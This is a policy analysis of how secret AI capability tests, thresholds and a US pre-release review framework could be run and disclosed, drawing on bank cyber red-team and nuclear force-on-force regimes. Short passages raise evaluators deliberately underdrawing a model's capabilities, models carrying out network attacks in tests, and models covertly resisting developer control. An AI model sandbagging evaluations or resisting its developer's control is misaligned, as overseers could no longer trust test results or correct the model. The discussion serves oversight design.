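Few people need all of this material, so keeping it in separate files is safer than putting it in one document. A biologist who runs pathogen tests, for example, does not need the hacking tasks.

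The American government protects such files in two main ways. It classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could do, and a reader needs both a security clearance and a reason to see the particular document. It also has a category called "controlled unclassified information", which requires protection but no clearance, and NIST uses this category for its AITE test data. Clearances can take months and foreigners can rarely get them, while many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. An authority that classified all test items would therefore exclude some of the people best able to find mistakes in them.

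### From first draft to declassification

In the network example, an intelligence agency would supply a tear-line account of how criminals attack companies, and the testing centre would turn it into tasks with help from professional hackers. A named official should then decide what to restrict, paragraph by paragraph, and record the reasons. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, already requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are classified. Without such marks, an agency can end up withholding a whole document because it contains one secret number.

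The authority must also decide who may read the annex. An assessor needs accreditation, and its staff need background checks. At least one cleared reader should work for neither the developer nor the people who wrote the annex, so that someone independent can check the tasks for mistakes.

The public method refers to the annex without repeating its contents. It could require assessors to run the current version of the network task set and report the share of tasks solved. It could also state the number of tasks and the date of the last change. Nuclear regulators use a similar arrangement for the attacks that power plants must withstand.

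The authority can even prove that it did not move a secret threshold after seeing a result. Before testing, it takes the threshold *t* and a long random number *r*, and publishes

c = H(t, r)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. When the threshold goes out of use, the authority publishes *t* and *r*, and anyone can check that they produce *c*. A judge or a cleared inspector could check earlier. The random number is essential because there are only 1,001 possible thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of a tenth of a point. Without it, an outsider could hash them all in a moment and see which one matched. The procedure proves that the number stayed the same, though it cannot show that the number was sensible.

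The assessor should not learn the threshold before submitting its score. If it knew that 20% was the limit, it could settle doubtful cases to get the verdict it wanted.

The authority then receives the full result, and the public receives a shorter version. For the network test, the public version could give the model and annex versions, the verdict, the assessor's access level and computing budget, the number of discarded tasks, and whether a second team agreed. The person who checks this text for secrets should not be responsible for the verdict, because they could use security as an excuse to cut an embarrassing sentence. A deadline would also help. For instance, the authority would publish the text unless the reviewer raised a specific objection within ten days.

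Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies something must set a date or event for declassifying it, and the default is ten years if the official cannot choose an earlier one. That is far too long for most AI tests, since the best models had outgrown the British institute's narrow cyber tasks by May 2026. Tying declassification to events makes more sense. The authority could release a hacking task once most users had installed a fix for the flaw it relies on, and could release a threshold once a new one had replaced it. Biology is different because a list of the steps at which amateurs fail remains dangerous even after every model can explain those steps.

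The material then divides roughly as follows.

| Material | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of attacker, the harm and the capability under test | Everyone | Readers need this to judge whether the test makes sense, and attackers know it already |
| Scoring rules, minimum computing budget and treatment of cheating | Everyone | Outsiders can find errors in these without seeing a task |
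| Each agency's role, the deadlines, and how to contest a result | Everyone | These rules concern officials and companies, and do not help anyone attack |
| Test items, solutions, rubrics and logs | Cleared assessors | Assessors need them to run and check the test, but publication would spoil it and could help attackers |
| The steps at which amateurs fail to make a weapon | Cleared assessors in that field | Assessors need them to design realistic tests, and others could use them as instructions |
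| Exact thresholds | Government, then cleared assessors once they have submitted their scores | Early knowledge lets developers and assessors aim for a verdict |
| Unfixed flaws in real systems | Government and the maker of the software | Assessors can use a practice system with a similar flaw |
| Intelligence sources and the abilities of named adversaries | Government | Assessors can work from the tear-line version |

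### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals with models' cyber capabilities and does not mention biological weapons, so the benchmark covers only part of what an annex might contain.

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the programme: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They had to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and setting the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers.

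Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, designating a particular model, or both. Liu interprets it as both in the Federation of American Scientists proposal. This seems right, because the order names nobody else to set the threshold or designate models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". They choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order does not explain how officials would measure a model before they had access to it, so developers presumably have to provide some access when they first ask. An earlier draft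 set the government's access period at 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Section 3 does not authorise officials to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but they can still use their powers under other laws. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists procurement, research funding and export controls among the government's means of pressure, and suggests that leading developers may have little commercial choice but to participate if participation becomes expected for federal contracts.

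The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, relies on existing budgets, and leaves unclear what resources the technical work will have. The review would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow. Capacity is also a concern, because the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University.

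### From June to November 2026

The order soon reduced what the public could learn about the government's model reviews. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the American testing centre, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its reviews while the government implemented the order. The Journal's unnamed sources expected the centre to continue testing and working with other agencies. The centre had published such reports until then, so the pause withheld a kind of information that the government had previously considered safe to release.

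The government also acted outside the framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to limit a new model to government-vetted partners.

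On 3 August, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. The Next Web reported that the benchmark and the threshold were classified but the framework was not. The official added that being unclassified did not mean the White House was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same day (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They asked what the standards were for restricting a model, who decides and under what legal authority, whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could respond or appeal. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary".

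Officials went over the framework with companies on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). According to them, the framework covers closed frontier models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but clearly defines neither condition. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company would limit its own employees' use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model.

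The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, but officials told the companies they were considering extending it to cover them (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but much of the industry still did not know what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could become partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

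On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. By mid-September, the government had sent it 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". On 15 September, the two sides filed a status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies share information about software flaws with the government, the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

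The government answered on 30 October with a letter and an index listing 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. When Bot Mutiny published its account on 6 November, it had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

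### What was classified and what was only withheld

| Material | Position by August | Position on 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | Classified under the order | Not part of the request |
| The threshold | Reportedly classified | Not part of the request |
| The framework's text | Unclassified but unpublished, according to a White House official | Withheld on national security and two other grounds |
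| Names of trusted partners | Unpublished | Withheld on national security and two other grounds |
| Legal authority | Unpublished | One draft order withheld as privileged, with no claim that it is classified |
| The testing centre's reports | Paused in June | Not part of the request |

The government's position on the framework seems to have changed between August and October. The government now relies partly on Exemption 1 of the freedom of information law, which applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the document after August, or the official who called it unclassified may have been speaking loosely. Or only a few lines may be classified, perhaps because they repeat the secret threshold. Executive Order 13526 allows agencies to classify a document after someone has requested it, but a senior official must take part and consider each document individually.

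Protect Democracy argued in September that the order calls only for the benchmark to be classified, and that the framework appeared unclassified because officials had acknowledged it and shown it to private companies. The second point is weaker, because the companies could have sent people with clearances.

The government's other two grounds do not depend on classification. One is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. It could cover details from AI companies, but it is less obvious how it covers rules that officials wrote. The other is privilege, which protects the president's communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Courts generally do not let agencies use the deliberation privilege to withhold a policy already in effect. The president's privilege can cover final documents,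 though in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on development aid that the White House had circulated widely in government. The 2013 ruling will not help Protect Democracy much if the court finds that officials properly classified the framework.

### The case for secrecy

The administration's strongest argument for secrecy concerns the benchmark itself, and the critics mostly accept it. A detailed test of offensive hacking could guide criminals, as Campus Technology points out, and help them measure and improve their own systems.

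There is also a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names. According to Bot Mutiny, the government says it withheld them because it drew them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. The government could have added that, even if each name might be harmless alone, a full list of the organisations with early access to a very capable hacking model would help foreign spies choose the partner with the weakest security.

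The framework may also contain sensitive passages. If it describes where the government stores models and how it controls access, it could help someone steal them. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Developers may also be unwilling to take part without confidentiality, because the scheme is voluntary and they would be handing over valuable unreleased products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already given the White House joint comments on a draft, and companies tend to be more candid when rivals and customers cannot read their comments.

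These reasons justify removing particular paragraphs and names, but it is harder to see how they justify withholding all seven pages of the framework. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any part for release, even though much of what the framework was meant to contain, such as the 30-day period, already appears in a public executive order. The government also warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security", but the public documents do not show which part of the framework would cause such damage if released.

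### The case against it

Most critics want only partial disclosure. Londoño (2026) makes one of the clearest objections in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Londoño accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out an attack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating it. In Londoño's view, an outside evaluation is meant to show other people whether a developer's safety claims are sound. A secret process cannot do that, and people will suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and political motives when it objects to one.

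Allen (2026) gives some support to that suspicion in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing on Protect Democracy's behalf that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. This does not show that any review under the framework was unfair. But if the reviews are fair, publishing the rules would help the administration prove it.

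Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA has great expertise in hacking, but even experienced testers can misjudge a model if they set too small a token budget or overlook cheating. The public cannot check whether the agency's general method guards against these errors.

Competition is another concern. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation sent with 27 other organisations, warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them. The signatories range from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may have to withhold some portions, but want the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. Smaller developers also cannot prepare for a review if they do not know what would trigger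 it.

The senators are more worried about foreign customers. They argue that businesses and allies will turn to Chinese models if access to American ones can disappear without warning or explanation. As evidence, they report that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June suspension of Anthropic's models. The increase shows what some investors expected, but not that customers switched. The senators' argument is still plausible, because a company that builds a product on a model wants to know what could make it unavailable.

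Publishing the framework would not meet all of these objections. If Axios's sources are right that it does not define "state of the art" or "national security risk", some of the criteria readers want do not exist, at least outside the classified threshold. Confirming this would still be useful, because officials have much more freedom under an undefined rule than under a secret but exact one.

### Publishing statistics without exposing the tests

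The government could publish how many models developers had submitted, how many it had designated, how long reviews took and how often a second team disagreed with the first. It could also publish the number of trusted partners in each sector. None of these figures would reveal a test item. Review times would be particularly useful because customers could see whether the 30-day limit held in practice.

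Publishing scores takes more care. An overall score on 400 secret tasks reveals nothing about the tasks, but a breakdown by skill might show criminals which parts of an attack a model handles best. Exact scores can also expose the threshold if the government publishes them alongside its verdicts. If it reported that models scoring 11% and 18% were not covered, while models scoring 22% and 35% were, readers could work out that the threshold was above 18% and no higher than 22%. If it reported only that all four models scored between 10% and 40% and that two were covered, readers could narrow the threshold no further than that range.

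It is unclear how much damage exposing the threshold would do. Developers have the most to gain from knowing it, and the order already lets officials share assessments with them "as appropriate". A criminal would learn little from the number without the test. The threshold probably deserves some protection, but hiding it from the public does little to prevent gaming if the companies being tested can see it.

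There are so few frontier models that a published count of designations could identify one, for example if only one company had released a model with strong hacking skills that quarter. This might matter before release, when the company's rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to know what it has built. It matters much less afterwards, because developers often describe their models' hacking abilities themselves and a release limited to selected partners is easy to notice. A report every six months, covering only models already released, would avoid most of the problem.

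Britain offers some reassurance, because its AI Security Institute already publishes results on the hacking abilities of named models.

### Publishing the criteria

A public criterion can describe a dangerous ability without revealing how officials measure it. For example, the government could announce that a model is covered if it can take over most of a well-defended company network without human help. Officials would then use the classified benchmark to determine whether a particular model met that description. Developers would know roughly what the government was worried about, and outside experts could argue that the description was too broad or missed something important.

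The amount of computation used in training could be an even simpler public trigger for the test. A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department run standardised evaluations of advanced AI, some of them classified, and would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Computation is a poor measure of hacking ability, and a smaller specialised model could escape testing. But developers can calculate it themselves, so they would know whether their models must be tested even if the tests are secret. The government could combine the two approaches by using computation to decide which models to test and the secret benchmark to decide which are covered.

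The criteria for trusted partners are probably the easiest to publish. Liu proposes in the Federation of American Scientists paper that NIST write them with advice from the NSA and CISA, and base them on what an organisation does. If the criteria were public, an electricity company or the maintainer of widely used software could see whether it qualified, and an excluded company could point to the criterion it met. The partners' names could remain confidential. Publishing the criteria would not remove favouritism, because officials would still choose among qualified applicants, but an obviously unsuitable choice would be harder to defend if it became public.

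### Making room for an appeal

The order does not provide an appeal, and section 5 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Although the scheme is voluntary, few developers would feel free to leave it after the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. This weakens the argument supporters could make that no appeal is needed because a developer that dislikes the result can leave. The senators asked about notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, time limits, and reconsideration or appeal.

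All of these could work without making the tests public. The government would send the developer an unclassified summary of its reasons, for instance that the model had taken control of several machines in a simulated network. The developer could reply that a fault in the test environment had left a password exposed. If the dispute depended on particular tasks, the developer's cleared staff could examine them at a secure site, and a second cleared team could rerun them. Similarly, under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge in an American criminal case can let prosecutors replace classified evidence with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence.

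The main drawback is that the developer would see some held-out tasks, which the government would then have to retire. This should be manageable if appeals concern only a few tasks. In a case as close as the network test, a successful objection to one task could change the verdict.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because a 30-day period contains about 21 working days and the European Code of Practice treats 20 as suitable for most testing. An appeal begun after a full round of tests would have almost no time before the planned release to partners. The developer would do better to contest the designation itself, which comes before the 30 days begin. In an emergency, the government could impose a restriction at once and give its reasons within a few days.

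An appeal would also correct only wrongful listings, because no company will complain that the government wrongly left its model off the list. Someone else has to look for dangerous models that scored too low. Liu's proposed assessors, which include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would suit this work because they already have secure facilities, take no money from developers and have worked with the agencies that run the benchmark. The government could give them a sample of models that fell below the threshold and let them try to get higher scores with larger budgets and different tools. Because the Defense Department funds them, they might hesitate to embarrass the NSA, which belongs to the same department. Publishing the number of verdicts they disputed would make it harder for either side to hide a disagreement.

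## How banks and nuclear plants combine public rules, outside testers and secret threat data

Most critics of the secret American framework want the government to publish the rules and withhold only the dangerous details. Bank supervisors in Europe and the nuclear regulator in the United States have worked roughly this way for years. They publish the rules for a simulated attack, have outside specialists carry it out, and let only a few people see the details of the threat and the weaknesses it exposes.

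### One bank test from start to finish

Britain's financial regulators have used CBEST, a programme of simulated cyberattacks on important financial firms, since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and firms can also request one. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average length of a project at 9 to 12 months.

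When the regulator asks a large bank to take part, it first picks the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system, such as payments. The bank proposes the computer systems that support each service, and the two sides agree what the attackers should try to do to them, such as altering payment records. A small control group of senior staff runs the project under a code name. The bank also hires a threat intelligence provider, which works out who might attack and how, and a team of testers, which carries out the attack.

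The threat intelligence provider spends about ten weeks studying the bank as a criminal would. It looks for leaked documents and exposed servers, identifies groups that could plausibly attack the bank, and writes fictional scenarios based on real attacks. The testers turn these scenarios into a plan, and must link each step to a scenario and to one of the chosen services. The regulator comments on the scenarios and the draft plan at a workshop before the test attack begins. If the provider finds a serious weakness while researching, the bank can fix it immediately, and the testers may later act as if it were still there.

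The attack takes about 14 weeks and normally targets the bank's live systems, so the control group can halt it if something might break. The bank's security staff don't know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. Real criminals can prepare for longer and ignore the law, so the control group can compensate by giving testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, to let them try the later stages. The regulator must agree to this help, and the testers must record it in their report. The testers also give an opinion on how much further they could have got with more time and resources.

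The testers generally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, rather than receiving a pass or fail grade, and the regulator tracks the repairs, often for another 6 to 12 months.

### Who approves the testers

The Bank of England accredits the providers, and a public register on the website of CREST, a membership body for security companies, lists them. Providers must employ people who have passed CREST's examinations, and these people sign off all the main work.

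The bank under test chooses and pays its testers, which gives them a reason to please it. CBEST's main protection is that the regulator follows the work from scoping to the final report. Providers must also tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left vulnerable systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable result. The bank must report any manipulation by a provider to CREST. In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), the regulators encourage firms to change providers between tests and say they will ask why when a firm doesn't.

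The European Union approves testers case by case. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the bank checks candidates against published criteria and sends the evidence to the authority, which can block the contract. An outside testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more people with at least two years each, and the testing company must supply five references. The threat intelligence provider must be external. Some financial firms may use their own staff as testers for two tests out of three, but large banks supervised directly by the European Central Bank must always use outside testers.

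The European Commission noted in a memorandum that respondents to a consultation on the draft, which drew 111 responses, appeared very concerned about these requirements. The final regulation lets a financial firm hire a less qualified provider in exceptional circumstances if it takes steps to reduce the added risk. The EU's Code of Practice for AI instead lets a developer skip the test if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The financial rule seems better, because a test by a less experienced team will usually reveal more than no test.

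### From voluntary to compulsory tests

The EU's compulsory tests grew out of a voluntary scheme. In 2018, the ECB published a common method, TIBER-EU, which national authorities could choose to adopt. By April 2023, financial firms had undergone more than 100 tests, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since 17 January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to run such tests, normally at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) updated the method to fit DORA.

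*Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), from Eurofi, a forum on European financial regulation, reports that authorities have notified about 80 banking groups that they must take part in testing. If each group were tested once every three years, testers would have to complete about 27 tests a year, each with at least 12 weeks of active attack. An official quoted in the paper welcomed the new duty, although Danish financial institutions had been running voluntary tests since 2019.

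The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate to each test. The regulation encourages authorities to choose people who are not supervising the same bank, partly so that the bank can treat the test as a chance to learn. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB can make a bank repeat a test that breaks the rules, or refuse to issue an attestation. The attestation confirms only that the test met the legal requirements, so a bank with poor security can still receive one.

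### What the public learns about banks

Anyone can read the guides, the legal requirements, the criteria for providers and even the blank report forms. In its *TLPT/TIBER Test Summary Report* form (2026), De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, instructs institutions to leave detailed technical weaknesses out of the summary they give the authority. British banks likewise remove system names, network addresses and personal details from reports before sharing them, though regulators can ask for supporting documents. As a result, someone who stole the regulator's files would not find complete instructions for attacking every large bank. Leaving an AI test's full logs with a separate custodian would give similar protection.

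The British regulators also publish anonymised findings for the whole sector. Until 2023, they shared these only with participating firms, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The latest findings cover 13 assessments in 2025. The testers exploited unpatched systems, weak or badly stored passwords, overly broad access rights and poorly separated networks. They also found help desks that did little to check who was calling. Most of these are basic faults that other banks can look for without knowing which firms had them.

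The regulators counted 469 successful tactics in those assessments, or about 36 per test. This shows that determined attackers can still find many ways to make progress inside important financial firms. But the regulators did not say how many tactics the testers tried, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. They also included this analysis for the first time, so there is no earlier figure to compare. The published results help banks decide what to fix, but they are weak evidence on whether CBEST has made the sector safer.

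### The nuclear design basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attackers that a nuclear power plant must be able to stop, which it calls the "design basis threat". Its public rule, last overhauled in 2007, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider, and may attack from several directions at once. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

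Restricted guidance contains the details that would help someone plan an attack, such as the number of attackers and the size of their bombs. For sabotage of power plants, the NRC protects much of this as Safeguards Information, a category for sensitive but unclassified security details. Readers need a background check and a reason to see it, but not a full security clearance. The plant's security managers can read it because they have to build defences against the threat it describes. But an AI developer should not normally see the tasks in an annex.

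Because the rule is public, outsiders can object to what it omits. The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged the rule in court for not requiring nuclear plants to defend against attacks from the air. The two sides could argue about the omission without revealing restricted details, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

Outsiders could not check the restricted details in the same way. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the threat that plants must defend against after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NRC staff had asked the industry to comment on a draft and then removed some weapons that companies had objected to. The GAO concluded that this created the appearance that the NRC had based the changes on what the industry considered reasonable to defend against, rather than on what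 terrorists might do. The GAO's auditors could discover this only because they had access to restricted material. The independent reader of an AI annex would also need to see earlier drafts as well as the final version.

### How the mock attacks work

The NRC tests the defences with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach a "target set", a group of equipment whose combined loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use weapons fitted with lasers that register hits. If an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant must put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave.

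Unlike a bank's security staff, a nuclear plant's guards know that an exercise is coming. Armed guards must keep protecting the real plant during the mock attack, and a surprise could get someone killed. The advance notice probably makes the defence look better than it would be on an ordinary night.

Earlier exercises were even less realistic. In 2003, the GAO reported that the NRC had tested each plant only about once every eight years. Plants often added guards or barriers for the exercises, the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some of the weapons were rubber. Even so, the exercises of the 1990s revealed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. The NRC redesigned the programme in 2004, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 required it to evaluate each plant at least every three years. With roughly 55 plant sites, this means about 18 inspections a year.

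The law also requires the NRC to send Congress an annual report in a restricted and a public version. The public version gives the number of inspections and the number and severity of their findings across the industry. The NRC withholds the attack scenarios, tactics and specific weaknesses. Since 2006, it has also published the cover letters of security inspection reports for individual plants, which indicate whether inspectors found a problem but don't describe it.

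### When a guard company supplied the attackers

The redesigned programme needed a better-trained attack team. In 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, chose the security company Wackenhut to provide one. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half the plants its team would attack. The GAO told Congress that this raised questions about the team's independence.

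The conflict could distort results in both directions. Wackenhut's attackers had a reason to go easy on plants guarded by their colleagues, since the company could lose a contract if a plant failed. At the other plants, a failure might help Wackenhut win new business.

In January 2004, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, provided by a Wackenhut company, had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios shortly before a 2003 exercise. The guards did well, but officials learned little about how they would cope with an attack they had not seen in advance. Although the exercise belonged to a separate government programme, the failure was much like a leak of held-out test items.

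The 2005 law told the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest in its exercises. The NRC required a clear separation between the attack team and the companies' guard operations, and barred team members from attacking the plant where they normally worked. NRC staff designed the scenarios, ran the exercises and judged the results. The NRC also set standards for the attack team and said it would step in if the industry could not maintain an adequate and objective team.

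The industry still supplied the attackers after these changes. The changes made it harder for Wackenhut to choose an easy scenario or excuse a poor defence, but an attacker could still deliberately move a little too slowly or miss an opening. An AI assessor can similarly weaken a test by deliberately failing to draw out a model's full capabilities, which is another reason to have a second team repeat some of the tests.

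### What carries over to AI testing

Both regimes test how well an organisation defends something, so they would transfer most easily to tests of a developer's security. In a CBEST-style test, outside specialists would try to steal a model's weights from the developer's live systems without warning its security staff. A public rule modelled on the nuclear regime could require developers to withstand a well-funded criminal group helped by one employee, while a restricted annex specified the group's exact tools and methods.

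Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities are less similar, because the model takes the attacker's place.

| | Banks | Nuclear plants | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test examines | The bank's defences | The plant's defences | Often the model's ability to help or carry out an attack |
| Where the risk is | In known systems | At a known site | Wherever someone runs a copy |
| Usual time between tests | About three years | At most three years | Developers may release new models within months |
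| Evidence for the threat | Frequent real attacks | Military and terrorist experience, but few attacks on plants | Good for some kinds of hacking, disputed for several other harms |
| The authority's power | Supervisors can demand tests and repairs | The NRC can order changes or suspend a licence | Voluntary in the main US programme; the EU has enforcement powers |

After a poor test result, a bank can repair its systems, a nuclear plant can add guards, and an AI developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, later fixes will not reach the copies. A capability test therefore has to come before the release of the weights, whereas a bank can safely learn from tests of systems that have been running for years.

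The leg-up could be very useful in capability tests. If a model fails to get a first password in the simulated company network, an ordinary test might stop there and record a low score. With a leg-up, the assessor would give the model the password and see whether it could complete the rest of the attack. This matters because a criminal might buy the password from someone else. The report would have to list such a success separately because the model had help.

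Speed is a bigger obstacle. CBEST's four phases take about 34 weeks in total, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. Setting up the project and preparing the threat scenarios takes about 16 of those weeks. An AI authority could do most of this work in advance and reuse the scenarios for several models, because they would concern common threats rather than one bank's systems. The attack phase would still take about 14 weeks, far longer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

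In April 2003, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to prepare for a stronger threat. It gave them until October 2004 to comply and finished the public rule only in 2007. An AI authority could also update its annex first and revise the public method later, but it would need a firm deadline for the revision. Otherwise, the public method could end up describing a test that was no longer used.

The two regimes are also less helpful where experts disagree about the threat. A bank's threat intelligence provider can point to criminals who have attacked similar firms, and EU rules require at least three scenarios, only one of which may be speculative. Nuclear regulators have much less experience of attacks on plants, but they know a great deal about what small armed groups can do. AI hacking tests can draw on similar evidence, including incidents in which models broke into real organisations. There is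 much less evidence about how a model might covertly resist its developer's control. If an AI authority copied the EU's limit on speculative scenarios, it could neglect that threat until after the first serious case. It would do better to test both kinds of scenario and state in its public report which ones had no real precedent.

The authority's legal power affects how all the other parts of a testing scheme work. The NRC can suspend a plant's licence, and a bank that fails to satisfy its supervisor will have to deal with the same supervisor next year. That helps explain why regulators can run bank tests without a pass mark and still expect banks to fix what the testers find. Under a voluntary AI agreement, a developer could accept the test and leave the weakness in place. TIBER-EU's first hundred tests show that a voluntary scheme can train testers and improve a method before a law makes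 it compulsory, but the firms that took part were already among the most heavily regulated in Europe.

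## From a test result to a decision about a model

A bank that does badly in a CBEST test keeps operating while it fixes the problems. When a new AI model produces a worrying result, someone may have to decide whether the developer can release it. In the network test, the model solved 96 of 400 held-out tasks, just enough to place its true success rate above the 20% threshold, but most of the decision about release remains open.

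### Why a score cannot decide release

The 24% score describes a model with its safeguards switched off, so the actual risk depends heavily on how the developer makes the model available. If the developer publishes the weights, criminals can use the model in roughly that state. If the developer keeps it on its own servers, filters can block many hacking requests and staff can close suspicious accounts. If only companies that defend networks get access, they may mostly use the same skill to find weaknesses before criminals do.

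The decision also depends on which models criminals already have. Holding back the new model protects almost nobody if they can download one that solves 23% of the same tasks, but a delay could give defenders valuable time if the best model they can get solves only 5%.

The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 show how much a decision about a model can depend on its safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added more safeguards. Nothing public suggests that the models became worse at hacking during the 18 days of restrictions.

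A threshold therefore works better for starting a review than for deciding what happens to the model. If a model crosses it, that could oblige named officials to examine the safeguards, the release plan and the benefits by a fixed date, and to give their reasons in writing.

### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has an unusually explicit rule for this judgement, because a licensed IVO would have to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. In its simplest form, the condition is

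B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe, and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose B is $20 billion and L is $2 trillion, so the model passes if p is below 1%. If the IVO can only say that p is between 0.1% and 3%, the expected loss is between $2 billion and $60 billion, and the IVO cannot tell whether the model passes. The network test would not narrow that range much, because p also depends on how many criminals try, how well the filters hold and how quickly victims respond. If the developer then raised its forecast of the benefits to $80 billion, the model would pass at any p below 4%, even though it would be no safer than before.

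The bill's definitions also bias the comparison toward benefits. Harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident is large enough, so ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people would not count, while a benefit of any size would.

The rule has some merit. Any decision to release a model involves weighing benefits and risks, and it is better to do this openly. A fixed ceiling on risk could also block a model that would save far more lives than it endangered.

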